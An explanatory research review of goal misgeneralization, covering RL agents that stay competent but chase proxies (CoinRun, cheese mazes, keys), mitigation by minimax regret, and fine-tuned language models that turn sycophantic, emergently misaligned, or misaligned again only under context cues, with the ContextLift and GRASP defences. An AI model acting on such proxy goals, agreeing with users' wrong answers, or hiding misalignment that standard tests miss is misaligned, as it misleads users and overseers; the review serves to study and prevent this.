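A classifier that loses its shortcut usually just makes mistakes. An agent can do something more harmful, because it may still be able to navigate in a setting where its goal no longer matches the intended one. Training keeps correcting an agent's mistakes about how walls work because they lower its score in every maze, but a preference for redness goes uncorrected as long as all the doors are red, because it doesn't lower the score.

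Varied environments may increase this difference. Hubinger and colleagues model an environment with $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Training has a total amount of optimization $P$, which they measure in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. It can spend some of this on building a model that does $x$ bits of search for itself in each situation, at a cost of $f(x)$. It divides the rest among the $N$ situations by tuning the model's habits. Each situation then gets

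$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If $f(x) = x^2$, the best value of $x$ is $N/2$, as long as $P$ is at least $N^2/4$. With 2 kinds of situation, the model should do 1 bit of search, and with 100 it should do 50. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It suggests that a wider variety of situations favours models that work out what to do in new ones, and such a model could apply that ability to whatever objective it has.

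Belrose and Pope doubt that a goal can be separated so neatly from the ability to pursue it. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system considered more plans, it would find ones that the classifier wrongly rates as low-risk, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't get better at avoiding lawsuits in creative ways. Belrose and Pope think goals are better understood as patterns in behaviour than as separate parts of a network.

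The example shows why we shouldn't assume that a stronger search always pursues the inner objective more coherently. But the premise about competence can hold even if the model has no separate goal inside it. An agent with a set of habits for getting through mazes and another habit of heading for red things would also reliably reach the wrong object.

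## Agents that stay competent and pursue the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, jumps over obstacles, dodges enemies and scores by touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play it from the screen image (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They used 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

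The reward was correct, since the agent got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. But in the training levels an agent that ran right got those 10 points too, because the coin's position never changed. The rest of the layout varied a great deal, which is why the agent could cope with new levels.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which an agent does nothing sensible in the new setting.

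### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

To separate the two kinds of failure, we need to say when behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a system takes through its environment. It may be an agent, which acts to get a high score on some reward function $R$, or a device $d$, a fixed rule that responds to whatever it observes. We don't know which reward function or which rule, so each explanation averages over many candidates:

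$$p_{agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{agt}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{dev}(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability we give each candidate before seeing the path. The agent mixture, $p_{agt}$, is the probability of the path if we pick a reward function at random and run an agent that pursues it. The device mixture, $p_{dev}$, is the probability of the path if we pick a fixed rule at random and run that. Under this definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths there are, on average, more likely under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

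They checked the definition on a 20×20 grid. Each candidate goal was to reach one square, and each device responded only to the kind of square it was facing, such as a wall or an empty square. The first two columns of numbers in the table are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a smaller number means a more likely path.

| Path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability that it is an agent |
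|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders unless it meets a route it has memorised | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation classifies all four cases correctly. A path straight to the old goal square looks like an agent's because "reach that square" is one of the candidate goals, while no candidate goal explains the wandering well. But the researchers constructed these paths to represent the four cases rather than taking them from trained networks. They also say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose. For CoinRun and their other games, they judged the agents' goals by watching them play.

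In the definition by Shah and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different one. A model is capable of a goal if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would make it do the corresponding task well in that setting. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the task well there without tuning. The definition covers any kind of machine learning. Unlike the definition by Langosco and colleagues, it does not use mixtures, and it requires the model to be capable of the intended goal.

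One of DeepMind's agents shows why that requirement matters. The agent must visit coloured spheres in a 3D world, in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. In training, a bot that knew the order sometimes led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always headed for a wrong sphere. The agent got around obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the anti-expert into one wrong sphere after another and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could observe the penalties.

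They also turned the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Its reward was low again, and if "get to the top of the map" were among the candidate goals, the agent mixture might well explain its path better than the device mixture. This could then count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. But Shah and colleagues classify it as a failure of capability, because an agent that could no longer find its way around would have failed whatever goal it had. Training on upside-down images might fix this failure, but it would not stop the agent from following the anti-expert.

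This definition is weak because nobody has settled how much tuning counts as "a little." Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The CoinRun agent's habit was easy to prevent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and placing it randomly in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and saw the same failure. Their agent could collect coins anywhere in a level once training varied the coin's position, even if the coin stayed within the last 20% of the level during training.

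An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so both teams also tested their agents with the coin made invisible. In the replication, the original agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have. The coin may therefore have influenced their agent slightly, but not enough for the agent to collect it reliably.

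In another of their games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved it after training, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese placed randomly in a small region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always worked. The mice still relied on location until the region was quite large. A proxy goal can therefore survive training even if it sometimes fails during training.

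In a second version of the maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the mouse couldn't rely on location. At test time, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the mouse to seek lines rather than yellow things, and it couldn't have learned which they wanted from the training mazes.

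In the last game, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest takes one key to open. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the corner of the screen.

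Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys partly because collecting them gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

An agent's behaviour in these games could fit more than one goal. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level. The agents were trained using an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" examined both parts.

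They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. So the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

Then they made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The reward was for the coin, but the actor's behaviour fits "run right" and the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall".

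Correcting the critic might not correct the agent, since the actor can learn a different proxy from the critic's. A researcher who tried to infer the agent's goal from the critic alone would also have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### Shields, trees and redundant questions

Researchers moved the coin and the cheese in those experiments, but an agent can also leave its training distribution through its own actions. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which an agent gains a point for each apple it picks up and loses one whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, and a monster that runs into a shielded agent destroys itself and the shield. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

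One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then played for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters soon after step 25, which made shields worthless from then on. This agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though it favored them less strongly than an agent that always preferred shields would. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

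Even in the short episodes, the agent sometimes got points for apples and never for shields. But preferring shields lost it few points in those 25 steps, so training did little to discourage this preference.

In a related game, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learns continuously, and the environment never resets. At first the agent chops so poorly that any improvement raises its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" fit its experience equally well. Once it becomes good at chopping, it clears the forest and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to leave some trees standing. In runs where trees could not regrow once all of them were gone, the forest did not recover.

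This kind of failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluated an arithmetic expression, such as $j + o - 6$, after asking the user for the values of the letters. Each example had exactly two unknown letters. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns properly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering 8. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but all ten examples also fitted the rule "ask at least one question before answering".

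Shah and colleagues designed the shield, tree and arithmetic examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and Langosco and colleagues did the same with CoinRun, the mazes and the keys. Only InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting and the agent that followed the anti-expert came from projects with other purposes, and the shoplifting advice may have had a cause other than goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues say that examples chosen in this way tell us little about how often goal misgeneralization happens.

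Even a longer list of failures found by accident wouldn't show how common goal misgeneralization is, because people notice and report the agents that fail, and nobody counts the agents whose goals carried over to new conditions as intended. Shah and colleagues propose a better measurement, which is to take features that stayed fixed throughout training, vary each one at test time, and record what fraction of the changes lead to goal misgeneralization.

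### A thousand agents and their random seeds

Large experiments with small agents have begun to show what determines the goal an agent learns. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why the mouse preferred the yellow gem. They found a problem with the original test, which is that the game shrinks each image before passing it to the network. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the red line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The mouse may therefore have been unable to see the line in many of the trials behind the 89% figure.

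They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and had pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. The first hundred learned to reach a yellow line. These agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and, here, its training mazes.

Most of these agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which confirmed the original finding. A few had no preference, although they got around the maze just as well. When the line was green instead of red, the agents' preferences varied much more, with many going for the line and others for the gem.

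The explanation seems to be the way computers store colour. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent could therefore learn to find the yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. In the green grid, a green line looks exactly as the yellow line did in training. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see the green line, so it goes to the gem. An apparent preference for shape or colour may come from an arbitrary choice between two grids that worked equally well.

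To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another hundred agents on plain black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Each agent's choice helped predict whether it would prefer the yellow gem to the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents.

So the explanation is incomplete, and another result fits it badly. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background could see it in only one grid, so the researchers expected them to keep choosing lines. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents chose the line and half chose the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

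They also looked for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If such an agent turns up once in 512 training runs, a developer who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing one. The developer could also test one agent thoroughly, retrain with the same code and a new seed, and get an agent with a different goal.

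### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train a system, such as a language model, on one task and then on another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this affects an agent's goals. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on a different object. The resulting 108 agents each had to choose between two objects in 276 kinds of test maze. The mazes included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

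The mazes used to train these agents contained only one object, so the agents never had to choose between objects during training. Their choices were fairly consistent anyway. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, then used those scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in other pairs. About 90% of the predictions were correct.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result. Brown and Young attribute this to their use of convolutional networks, which other researchers have also found to favour shape. But the earlier mouse agents used convolutional networks too, so the preference must also depend on other things, such as how visible the objects are and which colours the designers choose.

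After the second stage of training, the agents also kept preferences from the first stage, even for features that the second goal lacked. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and assuming that an object is worth the sum of its features' values. In their model, training on a goal raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed amount.

In a simplified version of the model, suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, start at zero and rise until the goal is worth 8. Training on a red cross gives red a value of 4 and cross a value of 4. The next goal is a red ring. It is already worth 4 because it is red, so red and ring need to gain only 2 each. The agent ends up with these values:

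$$\text{red}=6,\qquad \text{cross}=4,\qquad \text{ring}=2$$

Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue ring, this agent will usually choose the cross, even though its most recent training rewarded it for reaching rings. Because the agent already valued red, that training taught it less about rings. If the second goal had been a black ring, which shares no feature with the red cross, the value of ring would have risen by 4. In the trained agents, too, shared features became stronger and new ones developed less.

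In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The model has 57 parameters for 298 agents, including a further set trained with irrelevant objects in the maze. It predicted the agents' choices better than a version that used only the last stage of training. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training could also predict the choices of agents with two. However, a version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

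Brown and Young used small agents, with 4.8 million parameters, and only one type of network and one training algorithm. They trained one agent for each sequence of goals. The random seed mattered a lot in the colour experiments, so some of the differences between individual agents may be due to chance. The broad patterns are more reliable because they appear across many sequences.

### Training on the rare levels

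Placing the coin randomly corrected the CoinRun agent because it created levels in which running right did not lead to the coin. Such levels are harder to find when nobody knows which proxy the agent has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that searches for them automatically.

They first sort levels by how the two goals compare. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. For example, if the proxy is "go to the corner", a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than $C$ below the best possible result on the intended goal. A maze with the cheese far from the corner is usually $C$-distinguishing.

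In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize average reward over the training levels. Suppose that the reward in each maze ranges from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner gets the best possible reward in 99% of the mazes and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average is within 0.01 of the best possible average. In practice, training stops at a policy that is close to the best, and it may stop at this one if a gap of 0.01 is close enough.

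If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes in deployment, and the agent loses more than 0.5 in each of those, its average falls short of the best by more than 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. If training can stop within $\varepsilon$ of the best average and $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, then some policy that meets this training standard pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best average there by more than $\beta C$. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce this policy, because that depends on inductive bias, which the theory doesn't cover.

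Their alternative uses regret. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the most reward that any policy could expect there and what $\pi$ can expect:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary, which is another part of the training program, chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$ on which the agent's regret is highest. Training then looks for the policy whose highest regret is lowest:

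$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary fills training with mazes in which the cheese is away from the corner. Even if these mazes were rare at first, the agent must now do well in them to get a good training result.

The adversary has to look for high regret, not just low reward. Otherwise, it could choose mazes where no agent can reach the cheese and there is nothing to learn. Regret in those mazes is zero because even the best agent gets no reward, so an adversary that maximizes regret avoids them.

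The second theorem guarantees that if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best solution to this problem, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible average in deployment by at most $\varepsilon$. If the policy can observe the whole level, a perfect policy would do as well as possible in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the one in deployment. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can observe only part of the level, and it also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst mix.

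### How well regret works in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid games. In one, the cheese is usually in a corner of the maze. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the fraction of distinguishing levels in the training data from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

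Domain randomization, the standard method, draws levels at random from the training data. In the game with cheese in the corner and the one with keys and chests, agents trained this way pursued the proxy until around 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the game with cheese on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. So the 2% that corrected the CoinRun agent can't be relied on in other games.

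They compared this with two methods that try to minimize the highest regret. Prioritized level replay stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random changes to stored levels to produce similar ones. Both methods generally trained on distinguishing levels more often than those levels occurred in the original data. With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based agents learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did with fewer.

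Both methods estimate regret, which requires estimating the best result any agent could get in a level. The researchers tried two ways of doing this. One solves each maze exactly with an algorithm written for that game. Combined with ACCEL, this approach was robust in all three games, even with the lowest nonzero fraction of distinguishing levels. But developers can't expect to have an exact solver for most real tasks.

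The more practical estimate uses the best result the agent has achieved in that level so far. This worked badly with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. The adversary then drops the level, even though the agent still needs to train on it. Such levels have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high score by chance, and the estimate stays too low.

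An adversary also can't choose levels it has no way of finding. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. The adversary found fewer distinguishing levels when the original data contained fewer, and when they became too rare, every method except ACCEL combined with the exact solver failed in at least some games. When the researchers allowed changes that could move the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original data had no mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

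The guarantee assumes that the designers can create the situations that matter and score them correctly. This is realistic for a maze but much less so for an AI that works with people. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it keeps booking restaurants and tries to talk her out of video calls. An adversary could have exposed this proxy only if the simulator could represent a pandemic, and few designers would have thought to include one. Where designers can't create such situations in advance, they would need other methods, such as training agents to ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

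## Language models fine-tuned on confounded data

Developers often adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples. The examples all demonstrate the task, but they may also share other features because of how people chose or wrote them. Fine-tuning can teach the model those features along with the task.

### Reviews that mention ambiance

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, built a simple confounded dataset from restaurant reviews, each with a sentiment score from 0 to 4. For the training set, they kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that didn't. Every score was correct, but a model could tell positive reviews from negative ones just by whether they mentioned ambiance. They tested the fine-tuned models on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern, such as negative ones that mentioned ambiance.

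On average, the models followed the shortcut on 40.3% of these reviews. A model that judged every review perfectly by its content would have scored 0%, and one that looked only for ambiance would have scored 100%, so the models seem to have used both. The figure may include ordinary mistakes that happened to match the shortcut, and it excludes any runs in which fine-tuning failed to produce the shortcut.

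Another group of models learned from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors. In each problem, a user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. These examples fit checking the user's arithmetic and simply agreeing with the user equally well. When users later proposed wrong answers, the models agreed 77.6% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between runs.

Africa and Mani asked how consistency training would affect such habits. Consistency training is a family of methods that train a model to produce outputs that agree with each other, using few or no human labels. In one version, the model generates several answers to a new prompt and is then trained on the one it assigns the highest probability. Another version trains the model to respond the same way with and without a cue that might bias it.

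Consistency training had no systematic effect on the ambiance shortcut. Across seven methods, about half of the runs (86 of 173) reduced it. In two models with 70 billion parameters, 9 of 10 runs reduced it, by 25.5 percentage points on average, but Africa and Mani treat these results as exploratory because they ran each method only once per model.

Sycophancy usually got worse, and only 43 of 174 runs reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a stable behaviour, since the sycophantic answers all followed much the same template of validation and praise. They suggest that methods which favour stable behaviour can therefore strengthen it. A model's own answers contain no new information about which rule its designers intended. If a model misjudges a review because of the word "ambiance", that mistake can become a label in the next round of training.

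The fine-tuning method that best resists spurious correlations can depend on the task. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on synthetic tasks with the degree of spurious correlation set to 10% or 90%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90%. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while SFT held up better on complex tasks that depend on a lot of context, so developers would have to test the methods on their own task.

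In principle, a pair of answers can show the shortcut leading to a worse answer, which a good answer alone does not. This helps only if the data includes such pairs.

### Insecure code and bad advice

The shortcut in the restaurant reviews was in the prompt, but the answers in training examples can also share a feature, such as the apparent intentions of whoever wrote them.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, including some about ethics and history. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), stress that the examples hid the flaws, as a malicious programmer would. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure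 code as teaching material, and the broad misalignment did not appear, so learning to write insecure code can't explain the effect by itself.

The size of the effect depends on the model, the data and the scoring. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter coding model and asked it eight general questions 100 times each. A language model acting as judge rated 59.1% of the answers misaligned. When the researchers left out incoherent answers, the rate was 4.0%. An incoherent answer doesn't show that a model has acquired bad aims, so the lower figure is the better measure of misalignment.

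In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion parameters and counted only its coherent answers. Training on insecure code had little effect, and the model gave misaligned answers 5.3% of the time. But after training on bad security, legal or medical advice, the same model gave misaligned answers to 34% to 38% of general questions, such as what it would wish for.

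Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by a confounder, which plays the same part as the hospital in the X-ray studies. Whoever specified the data decided both the task and the spirit in which the examples would carry it out. Every example therefore combined insecure code with a malicious persona, meaning a character in whose voice the model writes. A pretrained model can write as many personas, and the prompt affects which one it adopts. If $p$ is a persona, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

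$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{p} P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

On this account, fine-tuning raises $P(p \mid x)$ for the malicious persona on all prompts, including those unrelated to code. Suppose the malicious persona gives misaligned answers to half of all general questions and the ordinary assistant never does. If fine-tuning raises the malicious persona's probability on these questions from almost zero to 8%, then 4% of the answers will be misaligned.

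### Misalignment that returns with the context

Because $P(p \mid x)$ depends on the prompt, a model might almost never adopt the malicious persona on most prompts but often adopt it on a few. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would miss this.

A common defence against harmful fine-tuning data is to mix in ordinary requests paired with good answers. According to Mai and Kaczér, Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that models trained this way look aligned on the standard test questions but become misaligned again when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues called this conditional misalignment.

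Mai and Kaczér reproduced the finding with sets of 5,400 examples of bad advice on security, law or medicine. They added 1,080 unrelated requests with good answers to each set. They then asked the fine-tuned models general questions, with or without a one-sentence cue about the user's situation. For instance, a user might mention changing the passwords at work, without requesting security advice, and then ask how to make money quickly.

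This table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned, first for questions without a cue and then for questions with one.

| Training data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 36.0, then 63.4 | 37.7, then 69.5 | 34.4, then 75.3 |
| With unrelated good answers | 1.9, then 18.9 | 2.9, then 41.9 | 5.6, then 58.2 |
| With ContextLift | 1.2, then 2.6 | 1.7, then 6.1 | 6.0, then 12.8 |

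The cue brought back much of the misalignment that the good answers had seemed to remove. Cues about everyday matters, such as tidying recipe cards, had a much smaller effect. With these cues and the same good answers in training, the security model gave misaligned answers 1.1% of the time, the legal model 1.7% and the medical model 11.7%.

Diluting the harmful data had a similar result. When only 600 of 6,000 examples contained bad advice and the rest were ordinary conversations, misalignment was about 2% on questions without a cue and between 11.5% and 22.0% on questions with one.

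Mai and Kaczér treat this as a spurious correlation. In the second row of the table, every training prompt about security had a bad answer and every other prompt had a good one. Both "give bad advice when the user asks for security advice" and "give bad answers whenever security comes up" therefore fit all 6,480 examples. The good answers were no evidence against the second rule because none of them followed a mention of security. Mai and Kaczér think the model adopts the second rule because the topic is a simpler feature than the request, though they did not measure how easily the model could use each feature.

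### Good answers in the same context

One remedy is to add examples in which the user mentions security and the model gives a good answer. But a company that fine-tunes models for customers may not know that the data are harmful or which subject they concern. Mai and Kaczér's method, ContextLift, avoids both problems by taking the context from the customer's own data.

First, a program looks through the training prompts for opening sentences that come before any request. It recognises a request by a question mark or a phrase such as "can you", and it keeps openings of 6 to 60 words. It found 358 different openings in the security data, 632 in the legal data and 783 in the medical data. One of the security openings mentioned a flood of security alerts on a laptop.

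The program then takes half the usual number of unrelated good examples, 540 instead of 1,080, and copies each one, so the total number of training examples doesn't change. It adds one of the openings to each copied prompt, usually at the start, and leaves the good answer as it was. In one of the resulting prompts, a user worries about security alerts and then asks for the Instagram account of a character from the film *Frozen*.

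Originally, every prompt that opened with a worry about security had a bad answer. In the revised data, roughly 360 harmful prompts and 540 harmless ones opened this way, so the opening no longer determined which kind of answer to give, though the request still did.

ContextLift reduced misalignment on questions with a cue from 18.9% to 2.6% for security, from 41.9% to 6.1% for law, and from 58.2% to 12.8% for medicine. With the diluted data, it reduced the rates to between 2.0% and 4.1%. Mai and Kaczér trained three models for each condition, and in every comparison the worst ContextLift model did better than the best model trained with unrelated good answers alone.

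Copies without any opening didn't help. In the medical case, misalignment with a cue was 59.1%, about the same as before. Openings taken from everyday conversations, with no medical content, reduced it to 22.3%. In all three subjects, everyday openings achieved about three quarters of ContextLift's improvement.

The success of everyday openings doesn't fit the explanation very well. If the models had simply tied bad answers to a subject, good answers after remarks about other subjects should have helped much less than they did. The copies may also have taught the models to answer the question instead of the remark before it. Mai and Kaczér read all the misaligned answers that ContextLift failed to prevent. In 74% to 90% of them, depending on the subject, the model gave bad advice about something the user had mentioned in passing, such as a health problem described before a general question.

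Such an answer is closer to the narrow task the model was trained on than to broad misalignment. If models trained without ContextLift often did the same, part of their misalignment under a cue was bad advice that the question didn't ask for. Mai and Kaczér separated out cued prompts that a reader could take as a request for advice on the subject. On the remaining prompts, models trained with unrelated good answers still gave misaligned answers 17.0% to 52.4% of the time, and ContextLift reduced this to between 2.5% and 10.6%. But a model could answer the remark instead of the question on those prompts too.

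A model trained on bad advice with ContextLift is still unsafe. When users asked directly for advice on the subject of the training data, the models gave misaligned answers 93% to 99% of the time. This is deliberate, because the method has to preserve whatever the customer is training the model to do. On four harmless tasks, models trained with ContextLift scored at most 1.3 percentage points lower than models fine-tuned the ordinary way.

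It also protects only against triggers that appear in the customer's prompts, and would usually miss one in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or in the required output format. One of the harmless tasks, classifying contract clauses, had no usable openings, so the copies for that task were plain duplicates. Mai and Kaczér tested a single small model, and their test cues came from the same subjects as the openings. They point out that other triggers could exist even if the rate under their cues is low.

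### Removing a shared direction

ContextLift works on the data and requires knowing where a context sentence begins and ends. GRASP, a method from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, instead changes the updates that training makes to the model, and it requires no description of the spurious feature.

The method assumes that each training example's gradient, the change it would make to the model's weights, is the sum of a part from the malicious persona and a part from the task. All the examples share the persona, so the persona part should point in the same direction every time. The task part should vary, because one example might have a flaw in a database query and another a password written into the code.

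Suppose each of 100 examples pushes the weights one unit in the persona direction and one unit in one of ten task directions, with ten examples per task direction. After training, the weights have moved 100 units in the persona direction and only 10 in each task direction. A researcher could identify the persona as the largest part of the change without labelling any answers as misaligned.

GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. For each matrix of weights that fine-tuning has changed, it then finds the strongest direction of the change. This consists of a pattern $v$ in the matrix's input and a pattern $u$ that the change adds to its output in response. The method throws away the fine-tuned model, returns to the original and trains again. This time it subtracts from every gradient $g$ the part that lies along the direction it found:

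$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u v^{\top}\rangle\, u v^{\top}$$

The term in angle brackets is how much of $g$ lies along that direction. The second round of training can't make the model rely more on the direction, but it keeps whatever the pretrained model already represented there. Earlier methods deleted such directions from the model's internal signals, which could also remove information the task needed.

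Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the direction GRASP finds gets closer to the true persona direction as the task becomes more varied and the persona part of the gradient grows. If all 100 tasks in the example pushed in the same direction, the movement along it would also total 100 units, and GRASP couldn't separate it from the persona.

They tried GRASP on insecure code, on bad medical advice and on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of which leaned politically right. For the code and the medical advice, the side effect in the table is the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned. For the Reddit posts, it is the probability of a right-leaning answer to political questions, which was 0.336 before fine-tuning.

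| Training data | Side effect, ordinary training | Side effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning posts | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

On insecure code, GRASP also brought the misalignment rate to 0.0% when the researchers counted incoherent answers. For comparison, they tried using labelled answers to find the direction. That worked after one pass through the data, but after two passes 3.3% of coherent answers were misaligned again. With GRASP, the rate was still 0.0% after three passes.

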